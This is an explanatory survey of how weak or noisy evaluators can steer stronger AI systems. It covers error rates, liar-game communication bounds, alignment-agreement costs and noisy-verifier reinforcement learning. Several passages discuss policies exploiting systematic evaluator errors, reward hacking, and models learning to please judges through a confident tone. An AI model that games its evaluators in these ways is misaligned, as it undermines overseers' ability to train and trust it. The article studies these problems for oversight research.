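# How weak overseers can direct stronger AI systems when evaluation is noisy

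## What a weak evaluator is and how its feedback steers a stronger system

Developers steer an AI system largely by judging what it produces. A person, a smaller model or an automatic test judges an answer, a program or a proof, and the developers use the verdict to train the system further or to decide which outputs to keep. This worked without much trouble while the judges knew more than the systems. It becomes harder when a system does work its judges could not have done, because they get more of the verdicts wrong. Researchers study how wrong the verdicts can be before they stop moving the system towards what people want.

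Code review is an everyday example of weak evaluation. A reviewer has to say whether a program she could not have written is correct. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes human judges who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether it will run. In a controlled experiment reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers did poorly even on a small version of this task. They judged machine-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true at some point in a program. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both. Reviewers also run out of time. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that coding systems quickly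 produce more than people can check thoroughly.

The overseer is whoever wants a certain behaviour from a more capable system and tries to obtain it, which here is the person or organisation that wants working software. The evaluator is whatever scores the system's outputs for the overseer. Here it is the reviewer, but it can also be a model, a test suite or a proof checker, and the overseer and the evaluator are often one person. The system that writes the programs is called the policy when it is in training. The term comes from reinforcement learning and refers to a model viewed as a set of probabilities over the outputs it might produce.

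### When judging is easier than producing

Judging a piece of work often takes less ability than producing it, which helps the reviewer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped most on Sudoku, mathematics problems and 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. In Sudoku and 3SAT, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, while the time needed to check one candidate grows far more slowly. Code reviewers have a different advantage, because they need to find only one failure while the writer must get everything right. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewing model caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code. When they gave the reviewer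 less computation, the share it caught fell faster on machine-written code than on human-written code. Memory works in a similar way, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out, since people can pick a name from a list when they cannot recall it.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) extends the comparison to very hard mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then marked their own steps, and their marks were correct more often than their steps were. But a model that approved every step would have marked correctly as often as it had written correct steps, so the result shows only that the models marked more accurately than they would have by approving everything.

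The advantage disappears when checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Lu and colleagues found this for questions of specialist fact, where someone who does not know the chemistry cannot confirm a chemist's answer. The advantage also shrinks on hard problems. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models asked to check a solution tend to work out their own answer and compare the two. On hard problems their own answer is often wrong, which leads them to reject correct work. In the hard set, 39.1% of the rejections of correct solutions involved such a mistake.

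Wrong answers are also harder to catch when a stronger model writes them. In the same experiments, one fixed checker rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a small model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Strong models carry an early mistake consistently through to the end, so their wrong answers lack the contradictions found in those of weak models.

Writing the answer key, marking scheme or test suite is also a form of evaluation, and it has never been easy. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examines models that do this work. An evaluator who can judge whether a given answer is acceptable may still be unable to list all the acceptable answers, and every later verdict then relies on an incomplete list.

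### Weak, noisy and crude evaluators

People tend to call an evaluator "weak" for any of three reasons, which can occur separately. From here on, an evaluator is weak if it could not do the task itself, noisy if it gives wrong verdicts, and crude if each verdict carries little information.

A formal proof checker is very weak and almost free of noise. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step against the rules of logic. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The proof runs to 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No proof checker could have found it, but one independently written checker accepted all of it in under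 28 minutes, and several others also accepted it, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The checkers did not need to understand the ideas in the proof. A critic had found that one geometric condition inside it is defined as "true". In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) confirms this but argues that the proof is still valid, because an empty intermediate step does not undermine a conclusion that follows by the rules.

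The checker is highly reliable but not perfect. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel over many years, then a short spike in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by including four additional checkers with the software, and one of these has a formal proof that it accepts nothing inconsistent, assuming set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The software around a kernel can fail too. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, traced at least three proofs credited to one AI prover to a bug that made older versions of Lean report success without the kernel's ordinary check.

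A larger gap is that the kernel checks whether a proof proves the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement easier to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a competition problem whose Lean translation contained contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a prover could "solve" it without doing the intended mathematics. Their audit of five collections of Lean problems and their variants raised 4,833 flags, with some double counting between copies, and 398 of these came with a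 mechanical proof of the defect. For the Riemann hypothesis, people closed the gap by having experts in Lean and number theory vet the statement beforehand and using two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

A tired expert is capable but unreliable, the reverse of a proof checker. She could have written the program herself, so she is not weak, but at the end of a long day she approves mistakes she would have caught in the morning. UK AISI mentions a version of this problem in auditing, where nearly everything an auditor sees is fine and their attention drifts before a rare failure appears.

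A thumbs-up conveys little information, even when it is accurate and comes from a rested expert, because it doesn't identify which part of the answer was good. A written comment that a program fails on an empty list conveys much more.

### Measuring and classifying errors

Describing an evaluator's noise takes two numbers, how often it rejects good work and how often it accepts bad work. The accuracy figures from the experiment with programmers imply the following counts for 100 correct and 100 incorrect assertions.

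| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assertions | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| Incorrect assertions | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the evaluator accepts, here 0.74. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, here 0.51. Youden's index is the difference between them:

J = TPR − FPR = 0.74 − 0.51 = 0.23

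A perfect evaluator has J = 1. At J = 0, an evaluator's verdicts give no information about whether an output is good, and below 0 they are misleading. If an accepted output scores one point and a rejected one scores zero, J is also the average score of good outputs minus that of bad ones.

High accuracy can hide a low J. If 90 of 100 programs are right, an evaluator that approves every program is 90% accurate but has J = 0. The checker that rejected only 17% of a strong model's wrong answers had an FPR of 0.83 on them, so its J on that model's answers could not exceed 0.17, even if it approved every correct one.

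Noise also reduces the information a verdict carries. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions, a verdict at the programmers' error rates carries about 0.04 bits.

J does not distinguish false positives from false negatives. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct mathematics answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. On the same benchmark, a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. The language model's extra errors are mostly false positives, which matter more in training than false negatives.

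J also leaves out whether the errors follow a pattern. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguished random errors from systematic ones. Gupta and Joshi adopt that distinction and call some of the systematic errors exploitable:

- A random error depends on nothing in the output except whether it is good or bad. An experimenter who flips one verdict in ten by lottery produces errors of this kind.
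- A systematic error recurs whenever the output or the question has a certain feature. A checker that compares text character by character will reject "0.5" every time the answer key has "1/2".
- An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon, which any policy can learn to write.

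The same cause can produce different kinds of error. The tired expert's lapses are random if they are equally likely on any program, but systematic if they occur mostly on long ones. Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the evaluator, because a policy gains no reward from a loophole it never finds. Random errors mostly slow training as long as J stays positive, but exploitable errors can ruin it.

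### What overseers do with the feedback

The same verdicts can serve several purposes, and an error costs more in some than in others.

- The overseer answers the system's questions. A system that is unsure which of several things a person wants can ask, and narrow the possibilities with each reply.
- The evaluator scores outputs during training, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
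- The evaluator chooses among finished outputs. The system stays as it was, and only the selection changes.
- The evaluator labels examples, and the stronger model learns to imitate the labels.
- The evaluator decides after reading arguments, in which case it is a judge. In debate, AI systems argue before a weaker judge. The usual comparison is consultancy, where one AI system argues for its answer and nobody opposes it.

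Scoring outputs during training is the use with the most machinery behind it. In reinforcement learning a system tries something, receives a score (the reward) and shifts towards whatever scored well. For a language model, the policy writes several answers to one question, the evaluator scores each, and a training step adjusts the model so that answers above the group's average become more probable and the others less so. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the score from an automatic check, which compares the final answer with a key or runs the program against tests and returns 1 or 0. An evaluator that passes or fails answers in this way during training is a verifier. A common method, group relative policy optimization, gives answer *i* with reward *rᵢ* the weight

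Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose two of eight answers pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. A wrong answer that the verifier passes by mistake gets the same +1.73 as a right one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

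### Strengthening the evaluator or relying on generalization

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) describes supervising hard tasks as a yes-or-no classification problem for which nobody has the true labels, and sees two broad ways to approach it.

Scalable oversight methods try to improve limited evaluators so that they can supervise systems more capable than themselves, usually with help from AI. One such method is debate. A simpler one is to train a model to point out flaws, on the theory that a reviewer can confirm a bug more easily than she can find it. Leike reported that such a critic missed fewer bugs than an untrained model. People who used it were better at judging programs on average, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Tools can also help. When Trębacz and colleagues let a reviewing model see the whole codebase and run the code,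 it caught more serious faults with fewer false alarms.

The other strategy accepts imperfect labels and relies on the strong model to do better than them. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model, trained on a weaker model's labels, outperforms the weaker model. The hope is that the strong model already has the relevant ability and that imperfect labels are enough to bring it out. However, the strong model may instead learn to predict what the labeller would say, including the mistakes. It can learn systematic mistakes because they follow a pattern, unlike random ones, and a more capable model may be better at picking up that pattern. An overseer can combine the two strategies by using AI help to improve the labels and then relying on the strong model to improve on them further.

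## How many wrong answers communication can survive

Setting training aside, direction can be treated as a guessing game in which a capable system has to find out which of n possible behaviours its overseer wants. It may ask her yes-or-no questions, but some of her answers are wrong. Her weakness does not matter here, because she only has to know what she wants, not how to do it. If she never erred, each answer could halve the list, so 20 questions would identify one behaviour among 2²⁰ (1,048,576), a choice that amounts to 20 bits of information. Errors raise the number of questions needed, and past a certain error rate no number is enough. That rate depends on whether the errors are random or an opponent chooses them.

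### Answers that are wrong at random

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability p, whatever the question and whatever came before. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, worked out the most information such an answer can carry, its capacity in bits:

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty that the errors introduce. It is 0 if the overseer is never wrong and 1 if the overseer answers by flipping a coin. It takes 1/C answers to convey one bit.

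| Chance that an answer is wrong | Capacity (bits) | Answers per bit | Answers for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 38 |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 8.4 | 170 |
| 0.40 | 0.029 | 34 | 690 |
| 0.45 | 0.0072 | 138 | 2,770 |
| 0.49 | 0.00029 | 3,470 | 69,300 |

When the error rate is near 1/2, halving its distance from 1/2 roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to convey the same information. The programmers who judged machine-written assertions conveyed about 0.04 bits per verdict, so at their error rates, conveying 20 bits would take nearly 500 verdicts.

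These figures are minimums, and a good questioner comes close to them on long messages. The system keeps a probability for every behaviour and asks questions that split the total probability in half. At p = 0.4, a "yes" moves the two halves from 50–50 to 60–40. No single answer rules anything out, but after several hundred answers the probability concentrates on one behaviour. Asking 20 fixed questions repeatedly and taking the majority answer to each requires far more questions. For a 99% chance of getting all 20 right at p = 0.4, the system would have to ask each one roughly 260 times, or more than 5,000 times in all.

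The 20 bits measure the system's uncertainty, not the difficulty of the task. A system that already understands what people usually mean by a request starts with a shorter list. If it can narrow the list to 16 equally likely behaviours by itself, it needs only 4 bits, or about 140 answers at p = 0.4.

The capacity is zero only when the overseer's error rate is exactly 1/2. Above 1/2 it rises again, and an overseer who is wrong 60% of the time is as informative as one who is wrong 40% of the time, if the system knows to invert her answers. The system could usually find out which kind of overseer it has by using about a hundred questions with known answers. Ordinary training doesn't include this check, so the system learns slowly if J is just above 0 and learns the opposite of the right answers if J is below 0.

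An overseer also conveys a good deal more per answer if she admits when she doesn't know. If she knows the answer one time in five and otherwise guesses, she is wrong 40% of the time and needs 34 answers to convey one bit. She needs only five if she says "I don't know" instead of guessing.

### Answers chosen to mislead

Random errors fall on all the candidates alike, but an opponent who chooses which answers are wrong can put the errors where they do the most damage. Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam independently turned this problem into a game between a questioner and a liar. Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number up to a million if the liar may lie once. Andrzej Pelc proved that the answer is 25, as *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) recounts.

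Twenty-four questions are too few because they don't allow enough different answer sequences. In a game of q questions, each number can produce q + 1 sequences, one with no lie and one for each question where the lie might fall. No two numbers can share a sequence, or the questioner could not tell them apart. With 24 questions, a million numbers need 25 million sequences, but only 16.8 million exist. With 25 questions, they need 26 million, and 33.6 million exist.

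A fixed number of lies therefore adds only modestly to the number of questions needed. The game gets harder when the number of lies allowed grows with the number of questions. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, let the liar lie in up to a fraction r of her answers and asked when the questioner can always identify the target. They found a sharp threshold for r that depends on the rules of the game. The results for r exactly at the threshold come from a restatement of their theorem by Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (2004), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*.

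| Rule for the liar | Questioner can win if | At or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| At every point in the game, at most a fraction r of her answers so far are lies | r < 1/2 | From 1/2 up, the liar wins if there are three or more candidates |
| At most a fraction r of all her answers are lies, and she hears the questions one by one | r < 1/3 | From 1/3 up, the liar wins if there are five or more candidates |
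| At most a fraction r of all her answers are lies, and she sees every question before answering | r < 1/4 | At 1/4 the questioner still wins, but the number of questions grows with n; above it, the liar wins once n is large enough |

Below each threshold, a number of questions proportional to log n is enough.

Under the running cap, the liar can't save up lies for later. The questioner can repeat a question until one answer has come up too often for every instance of it to be a lie. This stops working when the cap reaches 1/2. The first answer must then still be true, but if there are three or more candidates, it can leave at least two. From then on, the liar can contradict those two in turn, so the questioner never learns which is correct.

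If only the total number of lies is capped, the liar can lie often early on and tell the truth afterwards. Suppose there are three possible target behaviours, A, B and C, with nine questions and at most three lies. At first, the liar gives each question the answer that is true of at least two of the three behaviours, so each answer contradicts at most one. Suppose that after seven questions her answers have contradicted C four times, B three times and A never. C is ruled out because it would mean four lies. She then answers the last two questions as if B were the target, which contradicts A at most twice. A and B both remain possible, and no other choice of questions would have let the questioner identify the target. The running cap blocks this strategy because, if B is the target, three of the first seven answers are lies. That is 43%, and it falls to a third only after the last two answers.

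*Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang, 2022) gives the general proof and traces the result to Elwyn Berlekamp's 1964 thesis. Berlekamp studied communication in which the sender can see what the receiver has received so far, and this is the same problem as the liar game.

The threshold falls to 1/4 when the liar can read the whole list of questions first. Each question divides the candidates into a "yes" group and a "no" group, so it separates at most about half of all pairs. Any list therefore leaves some pair that at most about half of its questions separate. Suppose 50 questions on a list of 100 separate such a pair. The liar truthfully answers the 50 that don't, then answers 25 of the others in favor of one candidate and 25 in favor of the other. Whichever of the two is correct, she has lied 25 times. A questioner who could adapt would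 notice that two candidates were level and use his remaining questions to tell them apart.

The questioner needs little freedom to adapt. Gupta and colleagues proved that a fixed number of batches of questions is enough to tolerate any fraction of wrong answers below 1/3, though the number of batches has to grow as the fraction approaches 1/3. An overseer could therefore answer a few successive questionnaires and keep almost all of this protection. It also helps if the overseer admits ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer. If the opponent can only blank out answers and not reverse them, the questioner can tolerate losing up to half of them with a fixed list of questions and nearly all of them if he adapts.

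Errors do more damage when an opponent chooses where they fall than when they are random. If 40% of answers are wrong at random, communicating one bit takes 34 answers. If an opponent can choose which answers are wrong, up to 40% of the total, no number of answers is enough. Real evaluators fall between these cases because their mistakes are unplanned but can recur when a question is repeated. The thresholds hold for the worst possible pattern of errors, so they also cover recurring mistakes, as long as the share of wrong answers to the questions the system actually asks stays below the limit. Some debate protocols rely on a similar bound on the share of wrong human answers.

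### Questions an overseer could answer

So far, the questioner could pick any set of candidates and ask whether the target is in it. In Spencer and Winkler's strategy, he ranks all the candidates by how many answers each one contradicts and asks whether the target has an odd rank, which no person could answer if the candidates were a million behaviours.

Dhagat and colleagues examined simpler questions about a number. A bit question asks about one binary digit, much as an overseer might say whether she wants a particular feature. A cut question asks whether the number is below some value, much as she might say whether a draft should be more formal than a sample. These questions work poorly when the liar sees the whole list in advance. At a lie rate of 10%, a long list of bit questions can identify a number from at most 32 possibilities, and a list of cut questions from at most six. The liar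 can use all her lies on one digit or cut-off, so the questioner has to ask about each digit or cut-off more than twice as many times as the liar can lie.

With bit questions and the same 10% of lies, adapting raises the limit only to 512 numbers. With cut questions, adapting lets the questioner find a number in any range, as long as fewer than a third of the answers are lies. This can take many questions, though. For a million numbers and 20% lies, the bound is 1,000 questions.

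About 100 questions are enough if the questioner may ask whether the number lies in a given block, where each block is half of a larger one. Suppose he trusts an answer that placed the number between 1 and 16. He asks about 1 to 8, and if the answer is "no", about 9 to 16. If he hears "no" again, the three answers cannot all be true, so he discards them and returns to the larger block that contains 1 to 16. The liar must lie at least once to waste three answers, so if she may lie in fewer than a third of all her answers, she eventually runs out of lies.

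In a related method that Gupta and colleagues explain, the questioner shows his current guess, and the answerer either supplies the next digit or tells him to delete the last one. Each instruction is sent as three yes-or-no signals. Any two instructions differ in two of the three signals, so an opponent must reverse two signals to forge an instruction and one to make it unreadable. One correct instruction undoes one forged one. If the opponent reverses somewhat less than a third of the signals, the correct instructions outnumber the forgeries. A system that shows its overseer what it has understood so far and lets her strike out the last step works on the same principle.

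The most efficient questions combine many features, such as whether an odd number of ten listed features should be present. Dhagat and colleagues note that such questions make error-correcting codes possible even with a fixed list of questions. But a person answers correctly only if she makes no mistakes on the ten features or an even number of them. If she errs on each feature 10% of the time, independently, her answer to the combined question is wrong about 45% of the time, and the number of answers needed per bit rises from about 2 to about 120. The theory favours combined questions only if they are no harder to answer than simple ones.

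### What has to hold for an AI system

Applying these results to AI requires assuming that the target stays fixed, the system's goal is to find it, the overseer understands the questions, and the system has an upper bound on her errors.

The target need not exist before the game starts. *The Rényi-Ulam Pathological Liar Game with a Fixed Number of Lies* describes an equivalent version in which the liar picks nothing in advance and only has to keep her answers consistent with at least one candidate. An overseer can therefore work out what she wants as she goes along, as long as she doesn't change her mind too late. If she changes it after 400 of 1,000 questions, her earlier answers are wrong wherever the old and new targets differ. Up to 40% of her answers could then be wrong, which is above two of the three thresholds. *Goal-concept identification*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital,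 discusses how to tell an AI system that "strawberry" does not include a plastic one, and assumes that the person already has a good idea of what she means. This assumption is reasonable for strawberries but less so for "a fair hiring policy".

The assumption that the questioner wants only to find the target is much stronger. Once he learns that the overseer approves anything written in a confident tone, he discounts her approval of confident answers. A policy trained to win her approval learns to write in that tone. Capacity therefore limits what the best possible listener could learn from a set of verdicts, but it doesn't predict what a model will learn when it is trained to score highly.

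Every strategy above also uses the limit on errors. A questioner who believes that at most 10 answers in 100 are wrong will eliminate any behaviour that contradicts more than 10 answers. If the overseer errs 15 times, the questioner eliminates the behaviour she wants and may settle on another with full confidence. The system could measure her error rate on questions with known answers, but those tend to be easy. A limit measured on a weak model's answers can also be badly wrong for a stronger model, whose mistakes are harder to catch.

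Current language models come closer to meeting the premise that the AI understands the questions than any of the other premises, since they speak the overseer's language. But a model and its overseer may still mean different things by the same words, and a separate body of theory covers that possibility.

### Communication without a shared language

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagine Bob, who has limited computing power, trying to get help from Alice, an extraterrestrial who can solve any problem. They share no language. Bob wants correct yes-or-no answers to some hard problem, and Alice is helpful in the sense that someone with Bob's abilities could get those answers from her.

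Bob tries possible interpretations of Alice one at a time. He uses each one to question her about her answer, as in an interactive proof, where a weak party tests a strong party's claim by asking follow-up questions. A wrong interpretation fails the test, and he moves on to the next. He succeeds on every problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Outside that class, for any method Bob might use, there is an Alice who would help somebody else but misleads him. Interactive proofs reach exactly the same class when the two parties share a language but Bob does not trust Alice, so misunderstanding limits him here as much as distrust does.

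Some misunderstandings are never discovered. If Alice consistently swaps "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "anticlockwise", her conversation with Bob still makes sense to both of them. Her swap is like an overseer inverting every answer, and Bob can discover it only if something outside the conversation depends on the difference.

Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended the theory from computational problems to general goals. A user seeks help from a server, as a computer does from a printer whose format it doesn't know, and an imaginary referee decides whether the user has reached the goal. The user can't see the referee's decision, so it relies on what they call sensing, a yes-or-no test it can carry out itself. Sensing is safe if it eventually gives a negative result whenever there is no progress. It is viable if some strategy for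 dealing with the server keeps the result positive. If sensing is safe, and viable with every helpful server, the user can reach the goal with any helpful server by trying strategies and dropping each one that fails the test. For one-time tasks that the user must know are finished, they proved that no strategy can work with every helpful server without sensing.

Sudan's *Communication Amid Uncertainty* compares the user to a tourist asking for directions in a language she doesn't speak. She can try one interpretation after another, provided she recognises her destination when she gets there. If she can't, she may end up in the wrong place and never know it. An overseer who asks for a secure program but can't tell whether a program is secure has the same problem. Safety rules out lasting false positives, because an evaluator who keeps accepting the same bad work ends the search with a wrong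 answer. Viability requires that good work can pass, but an evaluator who rejects a lot of it only slows the search down.

Trying every interpretation can be too slow to be practical. Juba and Sudan proved that the time required must grow exponentially with the length of the shortest protocol for understanding Alice, under the standard assumption that Bob cannot solve PSPACE problems alone. Their argument uses an Alice who ignores every message that doesn't begin with a secret password. With a 20-bit password, Bob may need about a million attempts. In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan (2010) acknowledge that critics objected to this inefficiency, and they reply that communication becomes more efficient when the two sides have compatible beliefs about each other.

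Work that Sudan summarises quantifies this for a simpler problem, in which a sender compresses messages for a receiver who has slightly different expectations. If neither side thinks any message more than four times as likely as the other side does, the mismatch adds about four bits, plus a constant, to the average message. The scheme requires both sides to have the same random numbers. This result is more directly relevant to language models than the alien example is, because a model trained on human writing starts with expectations fairly close to its overseer's.

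### The cost of agreeing on many goals

A single overseer with a single target is the easy case. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some AI, who must agree on M objectives. They start from different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them give expected scores within ε of each other on every objective. He proved that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

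M × N² × log(1/ε)

Ignoring a constant that the bound leaves unspecified, two agents with one objective and ε = 0.01 need about 27 bits, while ten agents with 100 objectives need about 66,000. If all 66,000 bits had to be sent through answers that are randomly wrong 40% of the time, it would take about 2.3 million answers.

The bound is stronger if the agents first build a shared set of starting beliefs and each message can shift an agent's beliefs by only a limited factor. The formula then gains a term proportional to the number of possible situations multiplied by the distance between the agents' initial beliefs. For open-ended tasks, the number of situations can be extremely large. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that developers should agree on a short list of objectives and concentrate oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

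The first formula supports a narrower conclusion. The communication required rises only in proportion to the number of objectives, so it is prohibitive for exponentially many objectives but manageable for 100. The bound also describes the worst case. Some objectives and starting beliefs require that much communication, but ordinary ones may need far less. In other respects, the lower bounds assume favourable conditions, with agents that reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and send honest messages without noise. Nayebi also analyses agents with limited computing power and finds that his protocol can take more computational steps than there are atoms in the universe, even for two agents and one objective. That figure is an upper bound for one method, so a better method might need far fewer steps.

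Agreement is also a different goal from direction. The condition is met once everyone's expectations match, even if they match because the overseer has adopted the system's mistaken view. In the liar games, the target is whatever the overseer wants, and only the system has to change its view.

Nayebi also argues that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people intended, is inevitable when there are very many possible situations. In the supporting theorem, agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If their beliefs differ only on events with total probability ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples to detect the difference, so one that shows up once in a million cases takes about a million samples to find. The theorem therefore shows that sampling will leave rare failures undiscovered. Whether a system comes to exploit them depends on how often training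 leads it into those situations and what reward it receives there, neither of which is included in the model of agreement.

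## Random evaluation errors in training: slower learning or reversed learning

A questioner who knows that 40% of an overseer's answers are wrong can allow for this before drawing a conclusion. In reinforcement learning, each verdict changes the policy directly, so a wrong answer that passes becomes more likely, just as a right one would. Random errors partly cancel over many answers, and the net effect depends on J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for group relative policy optimization, which compares each answer's score with the average for its group.

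### From scores to a change in the model

Take a single question, and let p now stand for the share of the model's answers to it that are bad. A training step has four parts:

1. The model writes a group of answers, each of which is bad with probability p.
2. The verifier scores each answer 1 or 0. Good answers pass with probability TPR and bad ones with probability FPR, so the average score is q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR, which simplifies to TPR − Jp. The standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
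3. The training code normalizes the scores within the group, which gives each answer its weight in the update, called its advantage. In a large group this is (score − q)/σ, and it averages Jp/σ for good answers and −J(1 − p)/σ for bad ones.
4. The update makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage.

The gap between the average advantages of good and bad answers is therefore

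Jp/σ + J(1 − p)/σ = J/σ

The speed of learning also depends on how a model stores its preferences. It keeps them as numbers that can take any value, called logits, and converts them into probabilities. With only two kinds of answer, one number z is enough to represent the preference for bad answers, where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If η is the learning rate, a bad answer with advantage A moves z by ηA(1 − p), and a good one moves it by −ηAp. Weighting these by how often each kind of answer occurs gives an average movement of −ηp(1 − p)J/σ. A small movement in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

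dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where t counts training steps.

### Three regimes and the speed of learning

Everything in this formula except J is positive as long as the model gives both good and bad answers, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above 0, the share of bad answers falls towards 0.
- If J is exactly 0, there is no average movement, and p changes only by chance.
- If J is below 0, the share of bad answers rises towards 1, and training removes the ability it was meant to strengthen.

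Suppose a verifier passes 70% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, a difference of J = 0.3, and half the model's answers are bad. The average score is 0.55 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.50, so the gap J/σ is about 0.60. With a perfect verifier, J = 1 and σ = 0.5, so the gap is 2. The model therefore learns about 3.3 times more slowly with the noisy verifier, but in the same direction.

Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and suggest that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. That estimate is about right when half the answers are bad, but too low later in training, when fewer are. As the model improves, almost every answer passes a perfect verifier, so σ shrinks, and dividing by a small σ gives the few remaining failures more weight. With a TPR of 0.7, 30% of good answers still fail, so σ stays near 0.46. By the formula, the verifier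 in the example takes about four times as long as a perfect one to reduce bad answers from 50% to 10%, and about eight and a half times as long to reduce them from 50% to 1%.

Rad and colleagues extended the formula to cover multiple ways of being right or wrong by grouping answers into recurring approaches. The sign of J still determines whether bad answers overall become more or less common. Among the good approaches, the one that was most common at the start gradually replaces the others, so the model becomes more accurate and less varied. As the bad approaches become rarer, their frequencies also become more equal, which slows their decline. The extension assumes that every bad approach passes evaluation equally often, so it does not cover evaluation errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

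### The support limit

If every answer is bad, p = 1 and the formula gives no movement, however accurate the verifier is. Feedback can make an answer more common only if the model sometimes produces it. This is the support limit, named after "support", the mathematical term for the set of outcomes that have some chance of occurring.

Even with a perfect verifier, learning is very slow near the limit. When 99% of answers are bad, p falls about 130 times more slowly than when half are. If the model writes answers in groups of eight and 1% of its answers are good, 92% of the groups contain no good answer. A perfect verifier fails all eight answers in such a group, so the model learns nothing from them. A verifier with an FPR of 0.4 passes about three of the eight at random, so training reinforces those three wrong answers and discourages the other five.

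Sampling more answers per question helps if good answers are rare but possible. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 64 answers contains at least one good one 47% of the time. *IsoCompute Playbook*, a study of how to divide computing power in reinforcement learning, found that a larger training budget justifies more answers per question, up to a point, and that on hard problems the benefit comes from covering more possible solutions. If the success rate is zero, more answers don't help, and the overseer would have to supply the missing answer another way, such as with a worked solution.

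The support limit also prevents some of the damage from wrong answer keys. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that a label affects training only if the model can produce an answer that matches it. If the model never matches a wrong key, it learns nothing from that question, but if it does, training makes it give that wrong answer more often.

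### Experiments with code

Rad and colleagues tested their formula by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, with eight answers to each, and randomly reversed some of the unit test results. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table gives the share of 594 separate problems that the model solved on its first attempt.

| J | FPR | Share of good programs rejected | Solved after training |
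|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The model solved 12.8% before training, so the direction of change matches the sign of J. The formula predicts only a slow decline at J = −0.1, but the model lost nearly all its accuracy in the time that training at J = 0.3 took to add two or three points. Rad and colleagues suspect that the model's answers grew longer as it got worse. The software gave zero to any answer that hit the length limit, which would have lowered J further.

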